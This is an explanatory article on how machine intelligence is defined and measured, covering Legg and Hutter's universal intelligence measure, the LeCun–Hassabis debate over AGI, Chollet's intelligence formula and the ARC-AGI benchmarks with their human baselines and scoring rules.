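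Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and K is uncomputable. To be sure of finding the shortest program, someone would have to run all the shorter ones and check what each produced. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can identify all of them in advance, so a shorter description might always turn up later. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer calculations approach the true value without ever reaching it for certain. A practical test would have to use a sample of environments and a substitute for K.

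The formula contains no human score, so an agent's Υ, unlike an IQ score, does not depend on how others perform. Legg and Hutter decline to guess what a human would score. Much of the brain is set up to handle information from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might do better.

Human preferences can still affect the measure through the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large, and a 30-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a billion. Deep Blue would score much higher in a language with a short command for the rules of chess. Legg and Hutter admit that the choice can change how agents compare, though they expect it to matter little for very capable ones.

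The extra weight on simple environments is also open to dispute. Some weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Their example is an IQ question that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but examiners want 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The IQ example is an odd defence, because it uses human examiners' judgement to support a measure that is supposed to do without it.

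Yampolskiy claims that on Legg's definition, AI was arguably already smarter than any human in 2020, since someone could combine all the existing specialist programs into one. But he is thinking of average performance across all possible problems, while Legg's formula gives most of its weight to simple ones. A hundred programs like Deep Blue, each excellent at one complicated task, would add very little to the score.

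### LeCun's objection to the name

LeCun reaches a conclusion like Yampolskiy's without the formal definition. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, he says that people really mean human-level AI when they say AGI, and that the name contains a "hidden assumption that human intelligence is general". He thinks evolution gave people the abilities that helped them survive and little else, which is why a $30 gadget can beat them at chess. He still says there is "no question" that machines will one day match humans in every domain.

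For some years he has preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, for the kind of intelligence that both humans and animals have. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he explained that his colleagues at Meta pronounced it "ami", the French word for "friend". He now chairs a company called AMI Labs.

In February 2026 he and three colleagues proposed a different replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) defines SAI as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure SAI by how fast a system learns something new rather than by how well it performs, because the list of possible skills is endless and nobody could finish testing them.

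Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist will usually beat a generalist, and that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. They partly rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all mathematically possible problems, most of which are patternless and never come up, so it doesn't show that one system couldn't do well at both tasks. They accept that one system might, if it had specialised parts.

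SAI is an improvement in one respect, because it would count abilities that people lack. But both halves of its definition still refer to people, and the definition depends heavily on the word "useful," which the paper leaves undefined. The paper rejects the label "general" for SAI, but a system that could learn to beat humans at everything humans do would meet most published definitions of AGI.

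### Hassabis's reply

The argument became public in December 2025, after LeCun said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis replied on X that "Yann is just plain incorrect here" and that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk posted that "Demis is right".

In his reply, quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he says generality is about what a system could learn in principle. He holds that human brains and the large models behind today's AI are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. He concludes that both could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.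 As for chess, he finds it amazing that people invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny the charge of confusion and say that humans are neither universal nor general. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they do not consider obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

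They are right that "enough time" can mean an impractically long time. In principle, a person could play like Deep Blue by working through its program with pencil and paper. But someone who took a minute over each chess position would need about 380 years, without sleep, to do what the machine did in one second. An old laptop with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, so being a Turing machine can't be what makes a person intelligent.

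Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is a better argument, because it concerns what real people have done. People learned to design aircraft even though evolution did not prepare them to. The chess gadget shows only that humans play chess badly compared with machines, not how many things humans can learn. Legg and Hutter drew this distinction in 2007, when they wrote that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. LeCun's scrambled optic nerve is much better evidence for his view, because it shows a problem with learning itself.

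LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Both accept that human brains specialise, and neither thinks people could learn everything in practice. They also largely agreed about the AI of the time. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos in January that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. They disagree mainly about what to aim for. LeCun thinks treating people as the model of generality leads researchers to copy people, while Hassabis thinks people are the best example of generality anyone has.

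### What a human yardstick hides

Even if human intelligence counts as general, it may be a poor standard for judging machines. Yampolskiy quotes François Chollet's observation that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, since a question that everyone fails is useless for ranking people. An intelligence test wouldn't include identifying smokers from retinal photographs, so a machine that can do this would get no credit for it, and testers could miss other such abilities entirely.

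The Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, penalises abilities that exceed human ones. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to decide whether it is a person or a machine. Legg and Hutter repeat the common objection that this tests humanness more than intelligence, because a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. In one such contest, a judge mistook a human for a machine, explaining that no person could know that much about Shakespeare.

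Human tests can also overrate machines. Pothos and Widdows (2025) point out in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that intelligence testing developed in schools that valued written answers, and that this preference has shaped how people view and pursue AI. That preference favors chatbots, which produce text, over a crow that can bend a piece of wire into a hook.

Suppose that a model can translate between a hundred languages but miscounts the chairs in a photograph. Yampolskiy wrote in 2020 that machines already translated between hundreds of languages. No human comes close, but a small child could count the chairs. If testers score the model by the percentage of people it beats, its translation score can't exceed 100, which it would also get by knowing one more language than the best human linguist. Its counting score would be near the bottom. If testers instead based the scale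 on the machine's abilities, an ordinary person would count chairs perfectly but have a severe language deficit, scoring one or two out of a hundred.

Neither scale is neutral, but there is a good practical reason to use the human one. Most people would assume that a machine able to translate a hundred languages can also count chairs, and a test with a human baseline shows them when it can't. This matters a lot if the machine will work in a hospital or drive a car. The sensible approach is to keep the human comparison and report separately what the machine can do that people can't.

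"Human-level" also depends on which humans are meant. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that definitions of AGI often assume a polymath, although people differ greatly in how many things they are good at. Yampolskiy similarly notes that only a tiny minority of people could do original research in quantum physics. A system could therefore have broader abilities than any individual and still be unable to do much of what humanity can do collectively.

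### How human are today's systems?

The likeness sense of AHI correctly describes where current models' abilities come from and, to a large extent, which abilities they have. The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, which he expected to stay dry longest. Language models didn't follow that order. They became fluent in conversation while robots, as LeCun complained in late 2025, still couldn't do what any cat can. A likely reason is that people have written down an enormous amount of conversation and almost nothing about how to land a jump. Pothos and Widdows also cite studies in which chatbots showed human-like biases and recognised emotional states.

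However, the likeness is far from complete. GPT-5's scores were more uneven than a person's would be, and a person who spoke a hundred languages would be unique. Calling such a system human-like may lead people to expect both too much and too little of it.

The step from "human-like" to "not general" doesn't work either. If "general" means able to learn anything that any agent can, people aren't general, and a machine can lack generality without being behind them. If it means roughly as broad as a person, a machine that fully resembled a person would be general. LeCun says that people who use the term AGI mean human-level AI, so a complete AHI in the likeness sense would be what they call AGI. LeCun doesn't think current systems qualify under either name, because they are not close even to animals in understanding the physical world and planning.

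Goldfeder and colleagues, and Goertzel before them, cared most about the ability to learn new things, which also has little to do with resembling humans. Mice, for example, can learn from experience though they aren't human-like. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, as The Decoder reports. He thought they still lacked the ability to learn from experience.

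## When a machine performs well, whose intelligence is it?

The most careful argument behind AHI in the source sense comes from François Chollet, although there is no record of him using the label. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates skill, how well a system does a particular task, from intelligence, how efficiently it learns new skills. People rarely need this distinction when they judge each other, because someone who plays chess brilliantly must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can probably learn plenty of other things. The same inference doesn't work for a chess program, because its engineers may have done the learning.

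Chollet imagines an engineer who solves an IQ test question and writes a program that outputs the answer. The engineer did all the thinking, and Chollet says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof. He uses this to explain an old complaint in AI research, that whenever a machine does something impressive, critics say the task never needed intelligence. He thinks the critics were mostly right that the machines weren't intelligent, although it took intelligence from researchers to build a chess program.

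Developers can give a system skill in two ways. They can build in priors, which are what the system knows before it meets a task, such as Deep Blue's formula for scoring chess positions. They can also supply huge amounts of experience. Chollet describes a simple table that stores situations with the best response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar old one. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game. OpenAI's program Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of Five being opened to public play, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. Five also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

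These two ways of gaining skill have different implications for AHI. Priors that engineers write into a program are human intelligence in a fairly literal sense, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes a score that rests on them as a measure of "the developer's cleverness". But experience need not come from people. A program can play millions of games against itself, for example, without a person choosing the moves. Chollet's argument is therefore broader than the source sense, because it also applies to systems that get their skill from an enormous amount of practice.

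### Tasks the developer did not foresee

Chollet thinks tests should measure generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike those already met. He distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is handling situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which is handling situations new to both the system and its developer. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs of cats and dogs and writes rules for telling them apart. The finished program has never processed these photographs, but the engineer has seen them all, so sorting them correctly shows only system-centric generalisation. Testing for developer-aware generalisation avoids crediting the system with knowledge that its developer put in.

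He also grades generalisation by how far it reaches:

- **None.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game never meets a surprise. A pocket calculator belongs here too.
- **Local.** The system handles new examples of a familiar task, such as new photographs of cats. Chollet put the deep learning of 2019 at this level.
- **Broad.** The system handles a whole category of related tasks, including situations that its makers could not have foreseen, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
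- **Extreme.** The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. In 2019 Chollet thought only humans, and possibly some other animals, could do this.

Chollet does not treat "universal" intelligence as a goal, a position close to LeCun's. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savannah and can also climb Everest, but would not survive on Venus. He still wants to use people as the reference point, because the tasks that matter to people are the only ones anyone currently knows how to assess.

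*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation calls the automation of most valuable work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. A system could do most paid jobs after developers had spent billions preparing it for each one, and still fail the foundation's definition. A bright ten-year-old, by contrast, can do hardly any paid jobs but learns new games in minutes.

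### Chollet's formula

Chollet also wrote the idea as a formula. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is:

score = value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Its intelligence is the average of these scores over all the tasks in a chosen scope. The full version also accounts for how likely training is to succeed.

Three of the terms use Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length that appears in Legg and Hutter's formula. Here, "the solution" means the shortest program that does the task well enough.

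- **Value** is how much people care about the task. Chollet accepts that this is subjective.
- **Skill** is the level of performance that the system has to reach.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. If the solution is 1,000 bits long and the starting system lacks only 900 of them, its priors are 0.1.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that training supplies, also as a fraction of the solution's length. Information that a slow learner needs to receive again counts again, so experience can exceed 1.
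- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the starting system and the shortest program that gets every training example right. (Chollet's text describes it as the share that these two things explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A teacher marks −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true, and the simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The teacher then marks the next point, −0.1, as true, so the rule fails. A longer program, which stores both earlier points and copies the label of the nearer one, gets it right. If the simplest rule had kept working, the difficulty would have been zero, and a system that followed the rule would have earned no credit for intelligence.

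In an example with invented numbers, four systems do the same task equally well, the solution is 1,000 bits long, and value and skill are both 1. Systems A and B each start with 100 bits of the solution. A needs another 400 bits from training. B has to repeat the same lessons many times and needs 40,000 bits, 100 times as many. The designers of system C built in 900 bits, and training supplies 50 more. The fourth system is a calculator whose designers supplied the whole solution.

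| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B, a slow learner | 0.1 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.012 |
| C, mostly built in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| Calculator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. But under Chollet's formula, A is about 80 times as intelligent as B and 19 times as intelligent as C.

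Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, because nobody knows the shortest program for a task such as recognising a cat. Chollet concedes that measuring priors fully would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors, and listing those priors openly. The formula is therefore more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

The formula counts priors only if they are relevant to the task, so knowing the kings of France barely lowers a language model's score on a puzzle about coloured squares. But the formula doesn't show whose intelligence a performance reflects. B and C both score badly, and only C's score is low because people did the work. Adding priors to experience hides this difference, so anyone arguing for AHI in the source sense has to look at what people contributed.

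### How human intelligence gets into a modern system

Chollet's engineer, who writes answers directly into a program, poorly represents how people make language models. People contribute in other ways, and some of their contributions last much longer than others.

| Route | What people supply | Does the ability stay when the people leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | facts, explanations, worked solutions | Yes, though the knowledge goes out of date |
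| Ratings | judgements about which of two answers is better | Yes, mainly for the kinds of answer they judged |
| Checkers | programs that mark answers right or wrong | Yes for skills the model has already learned, but a new field needs a new checker |
| Harness | tools, notes and strategies around the model | Only while the software stays and the task suits it |
| Prompts | instructions, hints, corrections | No |
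| Choice of problem | a decision about what to work on and when to stop | No |

Checkers are less familiar than the other routes but have become very important. When a model learns to write code, a checker runs each program and reports whether it works, and training reinforces the reasoning that produced working programs. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that reason before they answer can now automate any field that meets two conditions: the model already has enough knowledge of the field, and its answers can be checked exactly. Nobody has built a checker for the quality of a funeral speech, for example. Collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, so the foundation expects automation to arrive first where it is profitable.

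The foundation concludes that even the latest models "remain bottlenecked by human intelligence". This fairly describes what limits their spread, but it doesn't show that people supply the answers. An examiner who marks an answer wrong hasn't told the pupil the right one, so a checker contributes much less to any particular solution than a textbook does.

Checkers, however, make it easier to gain skill through practice. Developers can have a model invent new tasks like the ones in a test, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the real test may contain little that the model hasn't practised. The foundation thinks something like this has happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier puzzles.

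The entry for harnesses is the most likely to change. The foundation expects other good ideas to become part of the model, as chain-of-thought prompting did. Once they do, people will still deserve credit for the ideas, but the model will no longer need people to supply them.

Prompts and the choice of problem don't change the model, and they are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the final answer. If a physicist asks a model a well-chosen question, rejects nine bad answers and publishes the tenth, a reader who sees only the tenth will give the model too much credit.

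### Do language models only imitate what people wrote?

Training text is the largest human contribution, and many people think it settles whose intelligence a model displays. Chollet made this case in a 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. He called a language model a big "interpolative memory", meaning that it stores patterns from its training text and fills in the gaps between them.

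Patel offered a school maths problem as a counterexample. In a class of 30 students, one-fifth are 12, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, and the model has to say how many are some other age. Patel argued that the model must reason to solve it. Chollet replied that it could have stored a template for problems of this type and put in the new numbers. He was willing to call that reasoning in a weak sense, but he thought it was much harder to reason in the stronger sense, which means building a new method on the spot from pieces of old ones.

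Patel's other example is more difficult for Chollet. Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a dictionary and grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate it. Patel said the language was not in the training data, so the model can't have stored it. But the training data did include many other languages, and probably other grammar books. Most disputes about imitation involve tasks like this, which are new in one way and familiar in another.

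Chollet said at the time that he would change his mind if he saw enough cases of models adapting on the fly to something truly new. He has since partly changed his view. *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, accepts that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but still says that language models without the reasoning stage only memorise and interpolate. The foundation's report on its previous competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), found AI reasoning "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that models reason well only about subjects they already know a lot about.

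*ARC-AGI-3* adds that human reasoning has no such limit. That seems too strong, since nobody reasons well about tax law without knowing any. Chollet himself told Patel that effective reasoning needs memory. More plausibly, people need far less knowledge than a model does before they can start.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes "rain at four o'clock" in a diary only has to look out of the window, while a system that predicts the entry in advance has to forecast the weather. So a system trained to predict human writing isn't necessarily limited to the writers' intelligence, although some people go further than Chollet and say it is. Whether such training actually produces abilities beyond the writers' has to be tested. Current models have also usually had further training by trial and error, so "it only imitates" at best describes the start of their training.

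### The pupil and the teacher

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, written in 1981, had already described a machine that really would be AHI in the source sense.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers listing every possible typed conversation of an hour or less in which one side always makes sense, then storing the list in a machine. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that matches everything typed so far and replies with its next line. By Block's rough estimate, the list would contain about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but his argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. It would chat as well as a person, yet Block says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it showed would be its programmers'.

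Block expected the objection that any machine's intelligence is that of the people who built it. He replied that if engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own despite everything our parents did. But a programmer thought of and typed in every clever pun the lookup machine makes. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason is its use of language, not its inner workings as Block thought.

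A language model is a mixed case by Block's standard. Sometimes it repeats, almost word for word, a passage that a person wrote, and then the credit belongs to that person. But most of its replies are ones nobody had thought of before.

The usual defence of AI systems starts from the same point about parents. People inherit genes, learn a language that others invented and spend years at school. Patel pointed out to Chollet that showing a baby the axioms of set theory won't produce a mathematician, because children first need years of drill in algebra and geometry. Few people would accept that a pupil's essay belongs to the teacher, but that would follow if a model's work belonged to the people who wrote its training text.

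Chollet's best answer is to count what humans inherit as well as what machines do. He treats evolution as the "developer" of human beings and asks whether people can handle things it never prepared them for. They can, since they play the piano and solve linear algebra problems. He also thinks humans inherit little, because natural selection passes on information slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. Drawing on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, he lists four kinds of innate knowledge: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Schooling counts as experience, and a test can make it irrelevant by using only puzzles that need nothing beyond this innate knowledge. A pupil gets no credit for copying the teacher's solution, but does get credit for solving a problem the teacher never covered.

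This is a good answer, but the way it counts priors favours people. Chollet counts innate knowledge as a prior, but not the innate ways of learning that evolution had an extremely long time to produce, because he considers them intelligence itself. If training has given a language model good ways of learning, they should count as the model's own intelligence too. Chollet admits that the line between knowledge and ways of learning is subjective. So the fact that a model's abilities began with human text doesn't by itself show that they aren't the model's own.

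### Where an ability came from and where it is now

Another reply is that intelligence can come from people and still be located in the model. A model may have learned Portuguese from millions of Portuguese speakers, but none of them takes part when it translates a letter. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because a person at the other end hears the questions. The radio stops answering if that person leaves, whereas a language model keeps translating whether or not anyone who wrote its training text is still alive.

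Chollet could accept all of this and reply that the model may contain the skill without being able to produce new skills, just as a sheet of paper can contain a proof without being able to do mathematics. But he would then be conceding that the skill now belongs to the machine, and objecting only that the machine isn't very intelligent. Someone can hold that view without thinking that people are still doing the work.

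Reinforcement learning is a further difficulty for the source sense. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, so it can't have copied its strategy from people. AI's later results in mathematics may be better examples, although people often dispute how much those guiding the AI contributed.

Chollet argues that such systems gain their skill through extensive experience. He wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. This is a reasonable objection to calling them generally intelligent, but it is about the machines needing too much practice. Only the objection that people did the thinking would support AHI in the source sense.

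Patel asked why heavy practice should matter, since a model that has seen everything could do everything. Chollet replied that no model can see everything, because the world changes every day. He pointed to insects, many of which get by on behaviour fixed by their genes. If the human environment had been that predictable, he said, evolution would have given people a fixed program too, and they would not have needed intelligence. So skill that comes from practice works well for Go, whose rules stay the same, but is much less reliable for a doctor facing a new disease, when there is nothing to practise on yet.

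### Take away the help and change the task

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only if he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Without realising it, questioners tensed slightly while Hans tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, and he stopped when they relaxed. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell uses the horse as a warning about how people judge machines.

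Pfungst's method, together with Chollet's point about unforeseen tasks, gives a practical test for AI:

1. **Remove the human contribution.** Take away any harness that somebody wrote for this task. Use a plain prompt from someone who doesn't know the answer, and allow no hints or corrections.
2. **Change the task.** Choose one that needs similar abilities but that neither the system nor its developers have prepared for.
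3. **See what remains.** Measure how much of the performance survives, and how much help or practice it takes to recover the rest. Put people through the same thing for comparison.

Clever Hans fails step 1. A calculator passes step 1, because it works without its designers in the room, but fails step 2. A pupil who has only memorised the answers to last year's exam does no better than the calculator, while a pupil who understands the subject passes both steps.

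Training text is the one contribution that nobody can remove, since without it a language model would be an untrained network. People can't remove their upbringing either. The only way to test how much a model relies on its training text is therefore to change the task, and it is hard to be sure that a task is really new. Patel remarked that models have been trained on so much that it is difficult to tell whether a given example falls within their training. The best safeguard is to use newly written tasks that developers have never seen.

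The size of the change matters as well. Swapping the names in a maths problem is too small a change, while asking a translator to mend a gearbox is too large. When the ARC Prize Foundation designed the games for its latest benchmark, it treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Other researchers have borrowed methods from the study of infants and animals. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) lists several, including control conditions designed to catch shortcuts, variations in how the tester presents the task, and analysis of the kinds of mistakes a system makes.

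The same source also warns against confusing performance with competence, since a system can have an ability and still fail because the test is awkward for it. Patel raised this about Chollet's puzzles, which people see as coloured grids and language models received as strings of numbers. Chollet answered that models had no trouble with the format once they had trained on some of the puzzles, so the unfamiliar rules must be the difficulty. His answer rightly tested the alternative explanation. A tester who removes the help should also check that the system can still take in the task.

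How much help to remove is partly a matter of judgement. A notebook or calculator that the system uses for everything is part of its normal equipment, whereas a list of strategies for one particular game is the product of somebody else's thinking. According to The Decoder, Chollet sees only two possible positions. Either AGI is possible and will eventually handle new tasks unaided, as ordinary people do, or AI is a tool that will always need human intervention for each one. But people fall between these extremes. An apprentice electrician needs a lot of help with the first house, less with the second and hardly any with the tenth. If two AI systems both needed help with a new task, but one needed it only once, that one would have a much better claim to the resulting skill.

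## What have the ARC-AGI tests shown?

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the main attempt to put Chollet's account of intelligence into practice, by testing AI on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have prepared for. Leading models did badly on each of the three existing versions when it came out, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 now scores above 95 per cent on all three. People disagree about how much of that success comes from the model and how much from the software and practice its developers provided.

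### Two sets of puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, has a few example pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For instance, each shape might fall until it hits something. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds on average.

The ARC-AGI puzzles remained hard for computers for five years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. In 2024 the best contest entry solved 53.5 per cent by briefly training a neural network on the examples in each puzzle before answering it.

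In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, solved 75.7 per cent of a held-back set of ARC-AGI puzzles. With about 170 times as much computation, it solved 87.5 per cent. Chollet called the result a breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

Much of the dispute that followed was about o3's training. OpenAI had trained the version it submitted on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, and critics thought this made it a system built for the test. Defenders replied that the public puzzles are meant for training and that o3 earned its score on different ones. The higher score also cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. OpenAI never released that version, and the o3 it put on sale in April 2025 solved only about half of the puzzles at its medium setting. The December result was still important because no earlier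 language model had come close.

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles look like those in the first version but combine several rules, and people spend about five minutes on each. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with a score of 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54 per cent, at $30 per puzzle, by running Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a "refinement loop", which repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback.

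ARC-AGI-2 didn't stay hard for long either. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent in February 2026, less than a year after the puzzles came out. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 per cent in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The foundation also runs a yearly contest for systems that work offline with limited computing power. The contest's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026 (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

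The foundation suspects that practice on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. It found one clue while checking Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave the model grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the benchmark's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles or their answers.

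### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

In a game code-named cd82, for example, one key rotates a bucket and another pours paint. The player has to discover this, notice the small picture in the top left corner, guess that the goal is to copy it, and work out how to turn the bucket before each pour. The player has to find the evidence by experimenting, whereas the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 supplied examples that revealed the rule.

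The foundation set up its own game studio to make the games. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as green for "go", and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and inside versus outside. The first level of each game works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To keep out games that could be won by luck, the studio tested them with programs that pressed keys at random, and allowed them at most one win in 10,000 attempts per level (with some leniency for tutorials).

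There are 135 games, including 25 public ones that anyone can play. The foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, accepting a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 for its contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The foundation also tested people, paying members of the public in San Francisco $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted a little over seven minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models received the same information, including the available actions, and neither was told that this was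 an ARC-AGI test.

### Counting actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person, because the foundation wants to reward quick learning and not just eventual success. The rules changed after the launch, so what follows is the version in the foundation's technical report of 20 April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*. On each level the score is:

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

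Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. To find the baseline, the testers rank the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and take the upper-median person, such as the third of five. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as this person gets (1/10)², or 1 per cent. The limit of 1.15 stops an AI that finds a strange shortcut from earning a huge bonus. (The report's text says a level can score at most 115 per cent, but its formula squares the 1.15 and so allows 132.)

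Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. With made-up action counts, the calculation looks like this:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
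| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | fails | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 4.75 |

The game score is 4.75/15, or about 32 per cent. The score is also capped at the weight of the completed levels divided by the total weight. Here the cap is 10/15, or 67 per cent, so it does not change the score. Without the cap, an agent that completed levels 1 to 4 in far fewer actions than the baseline would score 88 per cent without finishing the game. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

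The agent in the table completed four of the five levels and scored 32 per cent. An agent that finished all five levels using twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25 per cent, which seems harsh, since only the second agent won the game.

The foundation adapted its measure from one that robotics researchers use to score how directly a robot reaches its destination. It squares the ratio to penalize systems that try everything until something works. It had reason to worry about such systems, because a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and explored from there won a preview contest in 2025. The network scored 12.58 per cent, far more than any leading language model managed the following spring.

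### Which humans?

The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. For many games six or more did, but a typical person might not finish them all.

The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed the level. If ten people try a level and five finish it, in 30, 40, 50, 70 and 120 actions, the baseline is 50. The person who took 70 actions scores 51 per cent, the person who took 120 scores 17, and the five who gave up score nothing. Even with bonuses for the two fastest, the ten people average about 43 per cent. Ordinary players are unlikely to score reliably above 90 per cent under this formula, although Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans do. An AI that scores 30 per cent is therefore closer to the average person than that score suggests, and one that scores 100 is well ahead of that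 person.

The Decoder reported at the launch that the original rule used the second-best of ten first-time players as the baseline and capped each level's score at 100 per cent. The foundation's April version is fairer to machines on both points.

Another objection concerns how the foundation chose the games. It chose 135 of 414 candidates, and sent games back for changes when too few people could finish them. That is reasonable for a test of things that are easy for people and hard for AI. But the benchmark therefore can't measure whether a machine can learn a kind of game that people find impossible, the same problem that Yampolskiy and Chollet saw in intelligence tests.

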